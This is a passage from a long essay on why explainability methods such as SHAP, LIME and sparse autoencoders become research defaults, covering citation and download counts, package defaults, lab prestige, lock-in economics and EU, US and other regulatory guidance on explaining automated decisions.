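SHAP kept spreading after Kumar and colleagues published their objections in 2020 and Bilodeau and colleagues published their proofs in 2022. If its popularity were purely a cascade, it should have started to decline after the first paper, or at the latest after the second. Some users may have had tasks that the criticisms didn't affect, and others may never have read them. The cascade model also leaves out any benefit from using the same method as everyone else. Even when a method tests badly, sharing it lets researchers compare results, and reviewers already know how to read it.

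Sparse autoencoders fit the model a little better, since bad results led Google DeepMind's team to make them a lower priority, though only after several failures.

### A theory that comes with its own tools

In *The Molecular Biological Bandwagon in Cancer Research* (1988), the sociologist Joan Fujimura examined why many cancer laboratories turned around 1980 to oncogenes, genes that can help to make a normal cell cancerous. She argued that the approach spread because it combined a theory with a set of standard techniques. The theory gave laboratories in different specialities a common question. The techniques, for cutting, copying and recombining DNA, gave them a way to work on it that new staff could learn and that fitted into a grant or a doctorate. Each laboratory that joined made it easier for the next to find trained people, materials and funding.

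Fujimura uses "bandwagon" for any large movement of laboratories towards one approach, whatever their reasons. Joining was often a good decision because the package let people get work done.

SHAP similarly combines a theory, that only one way of dividing a prediction among a model's inputs satisfies certain axioms, with software that runs on almost any model and draws standard charts. Sparse autoencoders combine the superposition hypothesis with a training recipe and automatic scores. In both cases the theory gives people a reason to use the tool, and the tool quickly produces something to publish. But explanation methods have rarely been tested as directly as suspected oncogenes, which cancer researchers could put into cells to see whether the cells began to grow like a tumour.

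There is some evidence that explanation tools spread more easily than the debate about them. In *Multiplex coupling*, Aria, Cuccurullo and Spano (2026) grouped 3,488 journal articles from 2017 to 2025 with explainable AI in the title, once by the works they cite and once by their keywords. The two groupings were largely unrelated. Across random pairs of articles, the correlation between sharing references and sharing keywords was 0.04, so articles that cite the same works are often about different subjects.

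One group of 434 articles shared references on Grad-CAM and image networks, and these articles were unusually common in work on brain tumours and plant diseases. Another group of 380 shared references on tree-based models and made up much of the work on satellite images and financial fraud, including articles that used Shapley scores. The largest group, with 475 articles, cited surveys and conceptual papers about what an explanation is. This group was consistently linked across different settings only to articles about explainability itself.

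The map depends on the settings. Only 20 of the 50 links between the two groupings remained under every change that Aria and colleagues tried, including the links from the Grad-CAM and tree-model groups mentioned here. These links show where the methods spread, but not why. Grad-CAM, for example, may have reached plant pathology because it suits photographs of leaves.

### What the counts measure

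In *Rule of Thumb*, Rawal, Onitiu and colleagues (2026) put the combined citations of the LIME and SHAP papers at more than 100,000, without naming the index they used. In *Which LIME should I trust?*, a survey of LIME variants, Knab, Marton and colleagues (2025) reported that 21,343 papers had cited LIME as of 21 January 2025.

These totals show that the methods are famous, but they include papers that criticize LIME and SHAP or mention them only in passing. For *From Model Explanation to Data Misinterpretation*, Ragodos, Wang and colleagues (2024) searched the business literature and found more than 700 papers, many of which mentioned LIME or SHAP only as related or future work. They had to read the papers one at a time to find out which methods each had used, and they collected 150 that had applied at least one of the two. Of these, 91% used SHAP and 14% used LIME.

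Rawal and colleagues also counted uses of explanation methods in papers where scientists train a model on data about a phenomenon and then explain the model to form a new hypothesis about that phenomenon. They began with 1,151 articles from the Scopus database, used a language model to pick out 111 candidates, and checked those by hand. Of the 56 that used explanations this way, 39 used SHAP.

The 70% share is probably too high. Rawal and colleagues searched the chosen scientific fields for articles containing "SHAP", "explainable artificial intelligence" or "interpretable machine learning". An article could qualify just by naming SHAP, but one that named only LIME also needed one of the two general phrases. They were also arguing for a rival method of their own. Still, SHAP's lead was larger in the business papers, where the search included both names.

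Machine learning researchers themselves favour different methods. Moshkovitz and colleagues analysed 617 papers on explainability from three leading conferences (NeurIPS, ICML and ICLR) in 2023 and 2024, using a language model to answer 20 yes-or-no questions about each paper.

| What the paper did or studied | Share of papers |
|---|---|
| Proposed a new method | 77% |
| Claimed to test faithfulness | 56% |
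| Studied concept-based explanations, including sparse autoencoders | 31% |
| Studied feature attribution or saliency maps | 18% |
| Proposed a new way to evaluate explanations | 17% |
| Formally defined the objective of the explanation | 11% |
| Included a study with users | 11% |

The figures are approximate. Moshkovitz and colleagues checked 25 of the language model's answers and agreed with 22. The 31% also includes older concept-based methods, and sparse autoencoders only became prominent in late 2023, so the share for sparse autoencoders alone must be smaller. But conference researchers were clearly writing less about feature attribution than about newer approaches in the same years that SHAP dominated business research, so the default depends on the field.

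The gap between 77% and 11% helps explain how defaults survive. If few papers define what an explanation should achieve, there is no agreed standard for a new method to beat. Its inventors can show that it differs from a famous method or does better on a measure they chose, and the next group can choose another measure.

Moshkovitz and colleagues consider the objection that useful methods often come before theory, as they did in deep learning. They answer that deep learning had a clear signal of progress, because predictions kept getting more accurate, and that explainability has nothing comparable. This seems right for the field as a whole, but narrower tasks, such as detecting harmful requests, do have a clear signal, and the comparisons between sparse autoencoders and linear probes used it.

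### Habits that keep a default in place

Even papers that try to fix LIME help keep it central. Knab and colleagues list nearly 50 modified versions, about 20 of which are meant to make its explanations more stable. They found that researchers often compare new versions only with the original LIME. This is partly because about half of the versions have no public code, so other researchers would have to rebuild them from the written description. When experiments do include an improved version, it is usually S-LIME or BayLIME, which have code available.

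Suppose ten teams each publish a fix for LIME and show that it beats the original. A user learns that the original is probably not the best choice, but cannot tell which of the ten fixes to use instead. LIME is the only method that appears in all ten comparisons. It also has the most familiar name and gains ten citations from papers about its faults. The user may then reasonably go back to plain LIME, because choosing properly among the fixes would take a research project.

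Applied researchers habitually add a standard chart. In *CLE-SH*, Kim, Lee and Seo (2024) examined the 33 papers they could access from a search for biomedical papers published in the first week of April 2024 that named both SHAP and machine learning in the title or abstract. Of these, 28 included a SHAP summary plot, which ranks the inputs and shows how their scores spread across patients. Only 6 included a dependence plot, which shows how an input's score changes with its value and can reveal interactions. Most of the papers that showed only some of the inputs cut the list at a round number, such as 10 or 20, without giving a reason.

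The sample suggests that researchers mostly use SHAP for a ranking, which older and simpler measures also provide, and often don't use the extra information it offers about individual patients and interactions. But the sample is small and covers a single week, and Kim and colleagues wrote the paper to introduce software that automates a fuller analysis. The sample also can't show how many biomedical papers use SHAP, because every paper in it had to mention SHAP.

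A summary plot is a reasonable way to show what a model relies on, but Ragodos and colleagues found that 42% of the 150 business papers in their sample treated SHAP or LIME scores as facts about the world rather than about the model. Another 15% used wording that readers could take that way. One paper used SHAP to say which smartphone features customers prefer. Another used it to say what makes hotel guests satisfied, and advised managers to plan their services around the results. Well-regarded journals published 73% of all the papers in the sample and 76% of those that made this mistake, so papers in these journals were no less likely to make it.

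To see how much the mistake matters, Ragodos and colleagues simulated loan applications using a formula they had written, so they knew the true effect of every input. They trained a neural network that predicted approval with 86% accuracy, then used SHAP to explain its decisions. For one successful applicant, SHAP gave marriage a negative score, although being married slightly helps in the formula. It also ranked his record of late payments first, although credit score has the largest effect in the formula.

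SHAP divides up the difference between John's prediction and the average prediction. John had no late payments, while the average simulated applicant had 12, so his record probably accounts for much of that difference. The second result is therefore not really an error in SHAP.

Across 100 simulated applicants, SHAP did significantly worse than LIME at recovering the direction of each effect, the order of importance and the most important inputs. The researchers had turned off one of LIME's default settings to improve its results, so the gap might be smaller with the default settings. Business researchers still overwhelmingly prefer SHAP, and many of them use it to recover this kind of information. If they were choosing on merit for that purpose, more of them would probably use LIME or an ordinary regression, which estimates such effects directly.

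In a similar test, Rawal and colleagues altered a set of diabetes records so that age no longer correlated with the disease, and SHAP and LIME still gave age some importance. The researchers count this as a failure, but a model can make good use of a column that does not correlate with the outcome by itself if it helps to interpret the other columns. The scores may therefore describe the model correctly. The altered data would still not support a scientist who concluded from the scores that age affects diabetes.

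Ragodos and colleagues recommend using these scores only to suggest hypotheses, which researchers should then test in other ways. That would keep most of what makes the charts useful. But an applied researcher who learns the method from earlier papers in the same journal is likely to learn the wrong way to interpret the scores too.

### The influence of admired laboratories

Researchers give more weight to some people's choices than to others', whereas in the cascade example everyone is equally good at judging methods. Suppose the first to choose is a famous laboratory whose trials are right nine times in ten, and everyone knows this. A second researcher whose own trial disagrees should still copy the laboratory, because odds of nine to one outweigh odds of two to one, and so should everyone after that. The field now settles on the worse method only one time in ten, even though its choice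 depends on a single trial.

If the laboratory's reputation is undeserved and its trials are right only two times in three, people still copy it. The field is then wrong one time in three, instead of the one time in five it would be without a famous laboratory.

Some critics within AI safety think that admiration for a few groups kept research money and talent in mechanistic interpretability, the study of what networks compute internally, for longer than the results justified. Their main example is sparse autoencoders. They have fairly good circumstantial evidence. Anthropic produced the best-known demonstrations, and its chief executive, Dario Amodei, gives a central place in his short history of the field to Chris Olah, whom he had seen at work at Google, OpenAI and Anthropic. Amodei admits that what he saw there colours his view. Robert Wiblin, introducing an interview with Google DeepMind's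 Neel Nanda, describes enormous hype and growth from a handful of researchers to hundreds in five years. Anthropic and Goodfire also organised a meeting in August 2025 for academic and industry researchers to discuss the next five years (Potts, 2025, *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research*).

Cunningham and colleagues published their results on small open models shortly before Anthropic published *Towards Monosemanticity*, so the idea did not depend on one famous laboratory. The later work didn't either. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues, 2025) has contributors from more than a dozen companies, universities and non-profit groups. This range of affiliations makes it harder to describe the field as a few prominent researchers and their followers, though it doesn't prove independent judgment, since people in a dozen places could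 all read the same blog posts.

Researchers also had a good reason to pay attention to the large companies. Few others could train a dictionary of millions of latents on a commercial model, and until someone did, nobody knew whether the method would work at that size. When Anthropic found nameable latents in Claude 3 Sonnet, it gave other researchers evidence they could not have produced themselves. A list of citations doesn't show whether researchers followed a laboratory for its new evidence or for its name. The field's prestige was also limited. Potts writes that interpretability researchers are used to reactions ranging from scepticism to dismissal.

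The admired groups also disagreed with one another. In March 2025 Google DeepMind's team published its negative results, and a month later Amodei called for more work on interpretability. Researchers who took their direction from these groups would not have known which one to follow.

Doubt about a method can spread through prestige as quickly as enthusiasm does, and with as little detail. Hendrycks and Hiscott (2025) open *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* by reporting that Google DeepMind had made its work on mechanistic interpretability a lower priority. The team's decision was narrower and concerned sparse autoencoders.

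## How software makes one method the easy choice

A researcher can be right to choose a method they know suits the task badly, if the tools around it save enough time. Economists say a product has increasing returns when it becomes more useful to each user as more people adopt it. *Clio and the Economics of QWERTY* (Paul David, 1985) made the typewriter keyboard the standard example. Typists learned the layout that most offices had, and offices bought the machines that most typists could use, so a layout from the 1870s outlasted its rivals. Later economists disputed the evidence that any rival was much better, and the layout's long dominance doesn't by itself show that it was a bad one.

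Brian Arthur modeled the process in *Competing Technologies, Increasing Returns, and Lock-In by Historical Events* (1989). In a version with two explanation packages, six tasks in ten suit package A, the rest suit package B, and using the wrong package takes 10 extra hours. Each existing user of a package saves the next user 4 hours, by writing tutorials, fixing bugs or being a colleague who can read the output. People arrive one at a time, in random order, and choose whichever package means less work.

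Once either package is three users ahead, its lead saves the next user 12 hours. That is more than the 10 hours saved by using the package that suits the task, so from then on everyone chooses the leading package, whatever their task. B becomes that package about 23% of the time, although it suits only a minority of users. If each user saves the next one only 1 hour, a package needs a lead of eleven users before everyone chooses it, and B's chance falls to about 1%.

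In an informational cascade, people copy others because they treat other people's choices as evidence, and a little public evidence can stop the copying. In Arthur's model, everyone already knows which package suits their task, so a published test would change their choice only if it revealed a drawback that outweighed the benefit of using the more popular package. This may partly explain why SHAP kept spreading despite the published objections.

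### What the shap package offers

The example on SHAP's page at PyPI, the main public repository of Python software, uses two lines of code to explain a model and a third to draw a chart. The same lines work for scikit-learn, for transformers, and for XGBoost, LightGBM and CatBoost, three popular libraries that build models from many decision trees. According to SHAP's *Release notes*, this single entry point dates from August 2020. It selects an algorithm suited to the model to compute the scores.

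For tree models that algorithm is TreeSHAP, and its speed is a real technical advantage. With 30 columns, an exact calculation must consider about 1.07 billion combinations of inputs, and each extra column doubles the number. TreeSHAP sends all the combinations down the tree together. At each branch it records only what share of the combinations of each size would get that far, and at each leaf it considers only the inputs that the tree tested on the way there. The work per leaf grows with the square of the tree's depth, so a tree six levels deep takes roughly 36 steps per leaf.

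SHAP has a fast method for tree models, and LIME has no equivalent. Tree models are very common in business (Basu, 2025, *Explaining ML predictions with SHAP*), so many analysts can use the fast method.

XGBoost, LightGBM and CatBoost can each return SHAP scores without the shap package. By 2024, the large cloud platforms offered the method too. Amazon's SageMaker Clarify computed feature attributions with KernelSHAP. Google's Vertex AI offered a sampled version of the Shapley value alongside Integrated Gradients and a method that scores regions of an image. Microsoft's Azure could train a simpler model to imitate the customer's model, then apply SHAP to the simpler one. A bank that already used one of these services could get Shapley-based scores without choosing a package, though Google's customers could choose among methods.

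The package also draws the charts, from bars for a single prediction to the summary plots common in biomedical papers. Basu, in an article from a 2025 conference on scientific Python, lists these plots among SHAP's main strengths because they communicate results to non-technical colleagues as well. The article is an example of increasing returns, since the next analyst can copy its working code for a bank's marketing data and for smartphone sensors.

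Users also repair the shap package. The release of 28 May 2026 included work by 32 first-time contributors, who fixed plots that crashed, wrong counts of model runs and out-of-date examples. When the package had no new release between June 2022 and July 2023, users maintained their own copy, which the official project then merged back in. Users did not revive the lime package in this way, and its newest version, according to piwheels' *lime*, is from 26 June 2020. Version 0.54.1 of shap came out in October 2026. An analyst whose other software has been updated since 2020 has a practical reason to prefer shap, whatever the merits of the two methods.

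### What download counts show

ClickHouse's *shap* reports 7.5 million downloads of the package a month in spring 2025, and 301 million in total. A year later, DepScope's *shap* reported 3.3 million a week, which is nearly twice the earlier rate if the two services count downloads the same way. DepScope's *lime* gives an undated figure for LIME. PyPI Stats' *model-explain* reports a few hundred downloads a month for a small, newer rival.

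| Package | Downloads | Period |
|---|---|---|
| shap | 7.5 million a month | April–June 2025 |
| shap | 3,339,497 a week | March–May 2026 |
| lime | 110,140 a week | undated |
| model-explain | 351 a month | undated |

Shap leads lime by about thirty to one on these figures. The lead is only about three to one if we count the other packages that depend on each. Ecosyste.ms' *Projects* lists 203 for shap, and code.gouv.fr's *Package Usage* lists 64 for lime, although both counts are undated and probably old. In the business papers that Ragodos and colleagues collected, SHAP users outnumbered LIME users by between six and seven to one. SHAP is ahead on every measure, but the thirty-to-one figure should not be read as a ratio of users.

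Downloads are a poor measure of use. Many companies test their software automatically and may reinstall every package each time, so one team can account for thousands of downloads. Some organisations keep a mirror, a full copy of PyPI that fetches each new release. PyPI Stats leaves known mirrors out of its breakdowns because they are not end users, but other services may include them. People may also download a package without choosing its method. Anyone who installs model-explain gets both shap and lime automatically, and shap lists lime as an optional extra.

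The download counts also miss some users. DepScope's *shap* page for conda, a separate distribution system, showed another 30,680 downloads a week in March 2026. No count includes analysts who get SHAP scores directly from LightGBM, which has 17.6 million downloads a month according to PyPI Stats' *Best Alternatives to shap*. The Python Packaging User Guide's *Analyzing PyPI package downloads* describes download counts as generally of low value.

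### Settings that most users never choose

A package that makes a method easy to run needs defaults for any settings the user leaves out. For SHAP, these include which algorithm estimates the scores, which background data replaces missing inputs and how to treat correlated inputs.

The background data matters because every SHAP score is a comparison with it. Suppose a linear model lowers an applicant's predicted risk by 1 point for each £10,000 of income, and the applicant earns £30,000. Against background data in which the average income is £45,000, income gets a score of +1.5 and appears to count against the applicant. Against refused applicants, who earn £25,000 on average, the score is −0.5 and income appears to help. Both scores are correct, but the choice of background data would reverse what a lender told the applicant about the effect of their income.

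SHAP's standard tool for hiding inputs keeps at most 100 of the rows a user supplies, according to the package's documentation. If incomes have a standard deviation of £30,000, the average of 100 random rows will typically be about £3,000 off, which moves the score by 0.3 points. The limit is reasonable because using every row can be slow. In *interventional tree shap adult xgb*, an example from the Alibi explanation toolkit, explaining 2,560 cases against a whole training set took 107 minutes. But users may well not know that the package has discarded most of their data. Since May 2026 it has logged a message when it does so, but Python hides that message by default. An R package for the same method, described in R-universe's *Kernel SHAP*, uses 200 rows by default, so two analysts who both report "KernelSHAP with default settings" may have used different amounts of data.

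For tree models, the package's treatment of correlated inputs also depends on whether the user supplies background data. According to SHAP's documentation, since version 0.47 the package uses an "interventional" calculation, which breaks the links between inputs, when the user supplies the data. Otherwise, it uses TreeSHAP's older calculation, which weights branches by their share of the training cases.

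The two can give quite different scores. Suppose a tree refuses loans only to applicants with both missed payments and an overdrawn account. Of the applicants, 40% have both problems, 40% have neither, 10% have only missed payments, and 10% have only an overdrawn account. The model's output is 1 for a refusal and 0 otherwise, so the average output is 0.4. The two problems play the same part in the decision, and for a refused applicant their scores must add up to 0.6, the difference between the output of 1 and the average.

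| Call to the package | Missed payments | Overdrawn account |
|---|---|---|
| With background data | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| Without background data | 0.45 | 0.15 |

The second row applies to a tree that tests for missed payments first. Given only that the applicant has missed payments, the algorithm follows that branch to the second test. Of the training cases that reached it, 80% were overdrawn, so the expected output is 0.8. Given only that the applicant is overdrawn, the algorithm must weight both branches of the first test equally, so the expected output is 0.5. A tree that made the same decisions but tested for the overdraft first would swap the two scores.

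The GitHub discussion *TreeSHAP is not exact* concerns a textbook's claim that TreeSHAP computes exact Shapley values. A reader of the book had built a dataset and a tree in which two inputs were interchangeable, but the SHAP package gave them different scores. Lundberg, who created the package, replied that the original SHAP paper had defined the scores by conditional expectations, while the package by then used the interventional approach by default. He wrote that when inputs are correlated, no scores can be faithful to both the model and the data.

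Basu's tutorial passes only the model to the package, so a reader who copies that line gets the calculation in the second row. The tutorial warns that correlated inputs can make SHAP scores misleading, but readers still have to find out that an optional argument controls this. The choice of calculation may often matter little, as it did on Selbæk and Hammer's datasets.

### One default that changed after six years

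KernelSHAP has a setting that limits how many inputs can get a nonzero score. Under the old default, the package scored every input if it had sampled at least 20% of all possible combinations. Otherwise it used the Akaike information criterion (AIC), a statistical rule that weighs accuracy against the number of terms, to decide how many inputs to keep. The new default keeps the ten inputs that look most important and gives the others a score of zero.

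SHAP's documentation also gives the default number of samples, which is 2,048 plus twice the number of inputs. The effect of the change then depends on the size of the table:

| Inputs | Possible combinations | Share sampled | Inputs scored, old default | Inputs scored, new default |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | 4,096 | 51% | All 12 | At most 10 |
| 30 | 1.07 billion | 0.0002% | As many as AIC selects | At most 10 |

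The scores must still add up to the same total, so the remaining inputs get credit for what the dropped ones contributed. If twelve independent inputs each add about 1 point to a prediction, the old default gives each a score of about 1. For the same model, the new default gives ten of them about 1.2 and the other two 0.

The developers announced the change in January 2019. Users then saw a warning that the new behaviour would arrive in version 0.29 (an example in Contextual AI's documentation still shows the warning). That version came out in May 2019 without the change, which took effect in version 0.47.0, in March 2025. The function's documentation records the change, but SHAP's notes for that release omit it from a list of dozens of changes. An analyst who upgraded in 2025 and read only those notes would have had no reason to expect different scores.

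Ten is a sensible limit for someone who wants a short list of the main factors, and LIME has always had a limit. The new default limit is much worse for an auditor. If the model has 30 columns and race gets a value of zero, the model may ignore race, or race may have ranked below the top ten. The auditor can turn the limit off with one argument. The limit doesn't affect the large share of users who explain tree models with TreeSHAP.

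### Free dictionaries

Sparse autoencoders (SAEs) became easier to use in much the same way. SAELens, an open library, trains SAEs and loads pretrained ones. Neuronpedia, a public website, gives each latent a page with a label and the passages that activate it most, and visitors can increase a latent's activation and see how the model's answers change. In 2024 Google DeepMind released Gemma Scope, a free collection of more than 400 SAEs for its Gemma 2 models. SAEBench, which Karvonen and colleagues published in 2025, runs a standard set of tests on any SAE and came with more than 200 trained SAEs.

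Freely released dictionaries with named latents save a great deal of work. A dictionary of 73,728 latents for one layer of Gemma 2 2B has about 340 million weights. The model has 26 layers, so a full set has 8.8 billion weights, more than three times as many as the model itself. Someone also has to name the full set's roughly 1.9 million latents.

A linear probe needs a new set of labelled examples for every property, and nobody can publish probes in advance for every concept a researcher might think of. A student with a week to spare can type "deception" into Neuronpedia and have candidate SAE latents within minutes, while building a probe for deception starts with collecting and labelling a few hundred texts. SAEs take far more resources overall, but someone else has already trained them, so the student reasonably compares only the work that remains.

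Like the shap package, a free sparse autoencoder (SAE) comes with its maker's choices. The maker has chosen the model, the layers, the number of latents and the training text. The text can matter a lot. DeepMind's team found that further training on chat data improved its SAEs.

Users of standard SAEs also inherit the choice to describe one token at a time. In *Circuits Updates*, an informal series from Anthropic's interpretability team, Der, Kamath and Thompson (2026) call SAEs a valuable tool for studying safety-relevant behaviour but complain that even a short transcript can produce thousands to millions of latent activations, many of which concern syntax or particular words. To address this, they average the model's activations over a whole turn of a conversation and train an SAE on the averages. They had to train it themselves, on an open Qwen model and a large set of real chats.

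In one example, the chatbot wrongly gives 95 as the highest number below 100 that doesn't contain a 9. An ordinary SAE's strongest latents were about digits and arithmetic. The averaged SAE's strongest latent was about wrong answers to number puzzles, which is what someone reviewing the transcript would want to know. A judging model chose the averaged latents as the better description of the turn 77% of the time. When it picked the right turn out of ten from the latents alone, it did better with the ordinary ones (95% against 74%), because they often preserve the turn's exact words. Neither kind is better for every purpose, but only the ordinary kind is available to download for most open models.

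Newer releases have widened the choice of methods. In December 2025 DeepMind published Gemma Scope 2, which covers the Gemma 3 models from 270 million to 27 billion parameters. It adds transcoders, which are similar to SAEs but predict a layer's output from its input. Neuronpedia already hosted a tool, released by Anthropic in May 2025, that traces how transcoder units influence one another as a model produces an answer.

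The site now also hosts the Jacobian lens, a method that needs no dictionary. Anthropic introduced it in 2026 to read out the concepts that a model represents partway through its calculation. The lens averages Jacobians (tables of gradients that record how much each output number would change with each number inside the model) over many positions in a text. Very noisy gradients at some positions spoil the average. Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, describe an improved version, the J++ lens. It sorts the activations into clusters, computes a separate Jacobian for each and learns how much weight to give each cluster, which mostly means discarding the bad ones. In their own tests, it revealed the intermediate steps of a model's reasoning more reliably than two earlier lenses.

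The new lens comes with code, ready-made lenses and a demonstration on Neuronpedia. Like the old lens, it is a single table per layer, so users can swap it in without changing anything else. In Arthur's model, a newcomer loses because it starts with no users. But a method that fits into existing tools can benefit from their users' tutorials and habits, so the increasing returns benefit the platform more than SAEs.

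### Shared tools and shared errors

The strongest argument for using the same software as everyone else is that more people check it. Some errors in SHAP scores are easy to detect because the scores must add up to a known total. Alibi's developers found incorrect sums in some cases and linked to open reports of the same problem in shap. By default, shap now checks the sums for tree models. In March 2025 its developers fixed wrong scores for tree models with missing data, a fault that had appeared with newer versions of scikit-learn. A laboratory that wrote its own code might have made the same mistake and never found out. But until the fix, the fault could affect everyone who used that combination of packages.

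Free dictionaries also helped critics of SAEs. Kantamneni and colleagues ran their unfavourable comparisons on Gemma Scope, as did *AxBench*, so nobody could blame the results on the critics training their own SAEs badly. Karvonen and colleagues used their shared benchmark to show that SAEs with better scores on the usual measures were not reliably better at practical tasks.

Results from a shared tool are comparable only if the settings match. If a 2024 paper and a 2026 paper both applied KernelSHAP with default settings to the same 30-column model, the second would report at most ten non-zero scores where the first might have reported twenty, because the default changed in between. A reader could mistake the difference for a finding about the model. One sentence stating the package version, the background data and any limit on the number of inputs lets other people rerun the analysis even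 after the defaults change again.

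## How regulation and official guidance favour named methods

The main laws on explaining automated decisions in Europe and the United States do not mention SHAP or LIME. These methods are named later, in guidance, official toolkits and the advice that lawyers and consultants base on them. If an official paper lists SHAP as a way to explain a model, a bank's compliance officer has a reason to use it whether or not it suits the model, because the bank has to satisfy its supervisor.

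### What the laws require

Under the GDPR, the EU's data protection law, people subject to a fully automated decision can ask for "meaningful information about the logic involved". In the leading European case, an Austrian mobile operator refused a customer a €10-a-month contract because Dun & Bradstreet, a credit assessment company, had automatically rated her a poor risk. Dun & Bradstreet argued that, because of its trade secrets, it did not have to tell her more than it already had.

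In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), the EU's Court of Justice held that a person whose credit was scored automatically had a right to an explanation of "the procedure and principles actually applied" to her data. The explanation must be concise and easy to understand, so a complex formula or an account of every step is not enough. The credit-scoring company must explain the calculation however complex it is. The Court added that, for credit profiles, a national court could accept a statement of how much different personal data would have changed the result.

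That describes a counterfactual explanation, although the Court did not use the term or require companies to provide one. The words "actually applied" also seem to require explanations to be faithful. A company that relied on LIME might have to show that LIME's simple model matches what the real model did for that customer.

The EU's AI Act adds two duties. Article 13 requires the developer of a high-risk AI system to make it transparent enough for the companies that use it, which the Act calls deployers, to interpret its output and use it properly. Article 86 lets the people affected ask the deployer for "clear and meaningful explanations" of the system's role and of the main elements of the decision. The European Commission's AI Act Service Desk publishes the current text.

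| Rule | Who receives the explanation | What it must convey | Date of application |
|---|---|---|---|
| GDPR, Article 15 | A person subject to a fully automated decision | The procedure and principles actually applied | In force since 2018 |
| AI Act, Article 86 | A person affected by a decision based on certain high-risk systems | The system's role and the main elements of the decision | 2 August 2026 |
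| AI Act, Article 13 | Companies and public bodies that use a high-risk system | Enough to interpret the output and use it properly | 2 December 2027 for listed uses such as credit scoring, 2 August 2028 for regulated products |
| US Equal Credit Opportunity Act and Regulation B | An applicant refused credit | The specific principal reasons | In force |

The dates for Article 13 come from an amending regulation of July 2026, published on EUR-Lex. According to FPF's *EU AI Act Implementation Timeline* (2026), the amendment kept the Act's general starting date of 2 August 2026 and did not postpone Article 86.

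Article 86's current effect is unclear because it covers only high-risk systems, and the rules for classifying a system as high-risk don't apply until December 2027. The amended Act also exempts high-risk systems already in service by then, unless their design changes significantly afterwards, although systems for public authorities must comply by August 2030 in any case. Read literally, the exemption covers every credit-scoring system that a private lender uses today. A court might read these provisions differently, but a lender that received a request under Article 86 now would have grounds to dispute it.

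Article 86 also applies only where EU law does not already provide the same right. BEUC, the European consumer organisation, concludes in its position paper *Consumers' right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026) that the GDPR takes precedence where both would apply. Article 86 therefore matters most when a person makes the final decision but relies on an AI system. Wendehorst and Dorffner (2025) argue in their legal opinion, *Wissenschaftliches Rechtsgutachten zur Erläuterungspflicht nach Art. 86 KI-VO*, that Article 86 covers any use of a system that could substantially influence the outcome. They note that the Court of Justice had already removed much of the need for a separate right in 2023, when it held that producing a credit score can itself be an automated decision if a lender relies heavily on the score.

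In the United States, the Equal Credit Opportunity Act and Regulation B, which implements it, require lenders to give specific reasons for refusing credit. In a 2022 circular, the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau warned lenders that using a complex model does not excuse them from this duty. The bureau did not prescribe an explanation method, but it noted that post-hoc explanations only approximate a model and that lenders must be able to check the approximation. The bureau was interpreting existing law, so the duty to give specific, accurate reasons would remain even if the circular were withdrawn.

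### How the required answer favours a method

A law can favour a method without naming it by requiring the kind of answer that the method produces. The official commentary on Regulation B, for example, allows any of several methods for choosing the reasons for a refusal and describes two. Both were written for scorecards, which give an applicant points for each factor and add them up. A lender can compare the applicant's points for each factor with the average for all applicants, or with the average for applicants who only just passed. The factors with the largest shortfalls become the stated reasons.

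The choice of comparison group can change the reasons. Suppose the pass mark is 55 and an applicant scores 45:

| Factor | Applicant's points | Average of all applicants | Average of those who just passed | Shortfall against all | Shortfall against those who just passed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Payment history | 20 | 30 | 22 | 10 | 2 |
| Income | 14 | 18 | 20 | 4 | 6 |
| Length of credit history | 11 | 14 | 14 | 3 | 3 |

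The commentary permits two different answers. Payment history is the main reason when the applicant is compared with all applicants, but it comes last when the comparison is with those who just passed, and income is then the main reason.

SHAP would give the same numbers for this scorecard, with the opposite sign, if the lender used the same comparison group as background data. The match is exact only for models that add up separate effects, but a lender that replaces its scorecard with a forest of decision trees can still use SHAP to keep something close to its old procedure. This is a good reason for SHAP's popularity in lending.

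Under the commentary, a lender has to give little more than a list of factors. The commentary suggests that more than four reasons are unlikely to help an applicant, and the lender can name a factor, such as "length of residence", without saying how it counted. A feature attribution produces such a list directly, while a counterfactual produces advice that the lender does not have to give. The Court of Justice's example favours counterfactuals instead, because an Austrian company would need them to tell a customer how different data would have changed the result. A SHAP ranking could easily mislead her.

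A lender that operates in both places could use both methods at little extra cost. It is more likely to use only one if its lawyers treat "an explanation" as a single product that satisfies every law.

### How names enter official guidance

Companies want more detail than these laws provide. *The right to explanation in the AI Act* (2025), a manual that the Research Institute – Digital Human Rights Center wrote for an Austrian ministry, notes that Article 86 gives no detailed instructions for complying. The manual supplies model letters for companies to adapt and warns that courts may not follow its recommendations. BEUC wants EU guidelines on Article 86 because it fears the right could otherwise become a formality. Neither the manual nor BEUC asks for a particular algorithm, but the demand for practical detail gives others who write guidance a reason to name one.

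*Explaining Decisions Made with AI*, a 2020 guide from the UK's data protection regulator and the Alan Turing Institute, describes six types of explanation, including who is responsible for a decision and what has been done to make it fair. Only one type is mainly about the reasons for an output. LIME and SHAP appear in a technical annex with counterfactuals, partial dependence plots and other tools. Readers who only search the annex for a tool may miss that there is a choice to make, which is clear from the guide as a whole.

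ISO/IEC TS 6254, an international technical specification published in 2025, also pairs methods with the objectives they can serve. This is more useful than a list of methods alone because it starts from what people want to know.

Singapore's AI Verify, a government-backed toolkit for testing AI systems, goes further by including SHAP as its explainability test. A company supplies a model and data, and the toolkit reports how much each input contributed to the model's outputs. The test has no pass mark, and it is hard to see how it could have one. Fairness tests can measure a gap between groups and robustness tests a loss of accuracy, but no ranking of inputs is correct for every model. A company can therefore complete the explainability test without learning whether its explanation is accurate or answers anyone's question.

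The design still has advantages. Every company that uses the toolkit produces the same kind of chart, and a reviewer can spot an input that should not be there. But people may mistake a completed report for evidence that the system is explainable.

*Managing explanations* (Pérez-Cruz, Prenio and colleagues, 2025), a paper from the Financial Stability Institute at the Bank for International Settlements, summarises guidance that the International Association of Insurance Supervisors issued in July 2025. Under this guidance, an insurer's use of a complex AI system could depend on its also using tools "such as Shapley values or LIME". The guidance adds that users should recognise the limits of these tools, and that insurers could choose a simpler model where the risks are high.

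The association also suggests how an insurer could use SHAP to explain a premium. The customer would learn that driving history had a 40% impact, vehicle type 30% and location 20%. The sentence is clear, but SHAP scores are not percentages, and converting them removes information. Suppose the average premium is £500 and a customer pays £580:

| Factor | SHAP score | Share of the total size of all scores |
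|---|---|---|
| Driving history | +£160 | 40% |
| Vehicle type | −£120 | 30% |
| Location | +£80 | 20% |
| Everything else | −£40 | 10% |

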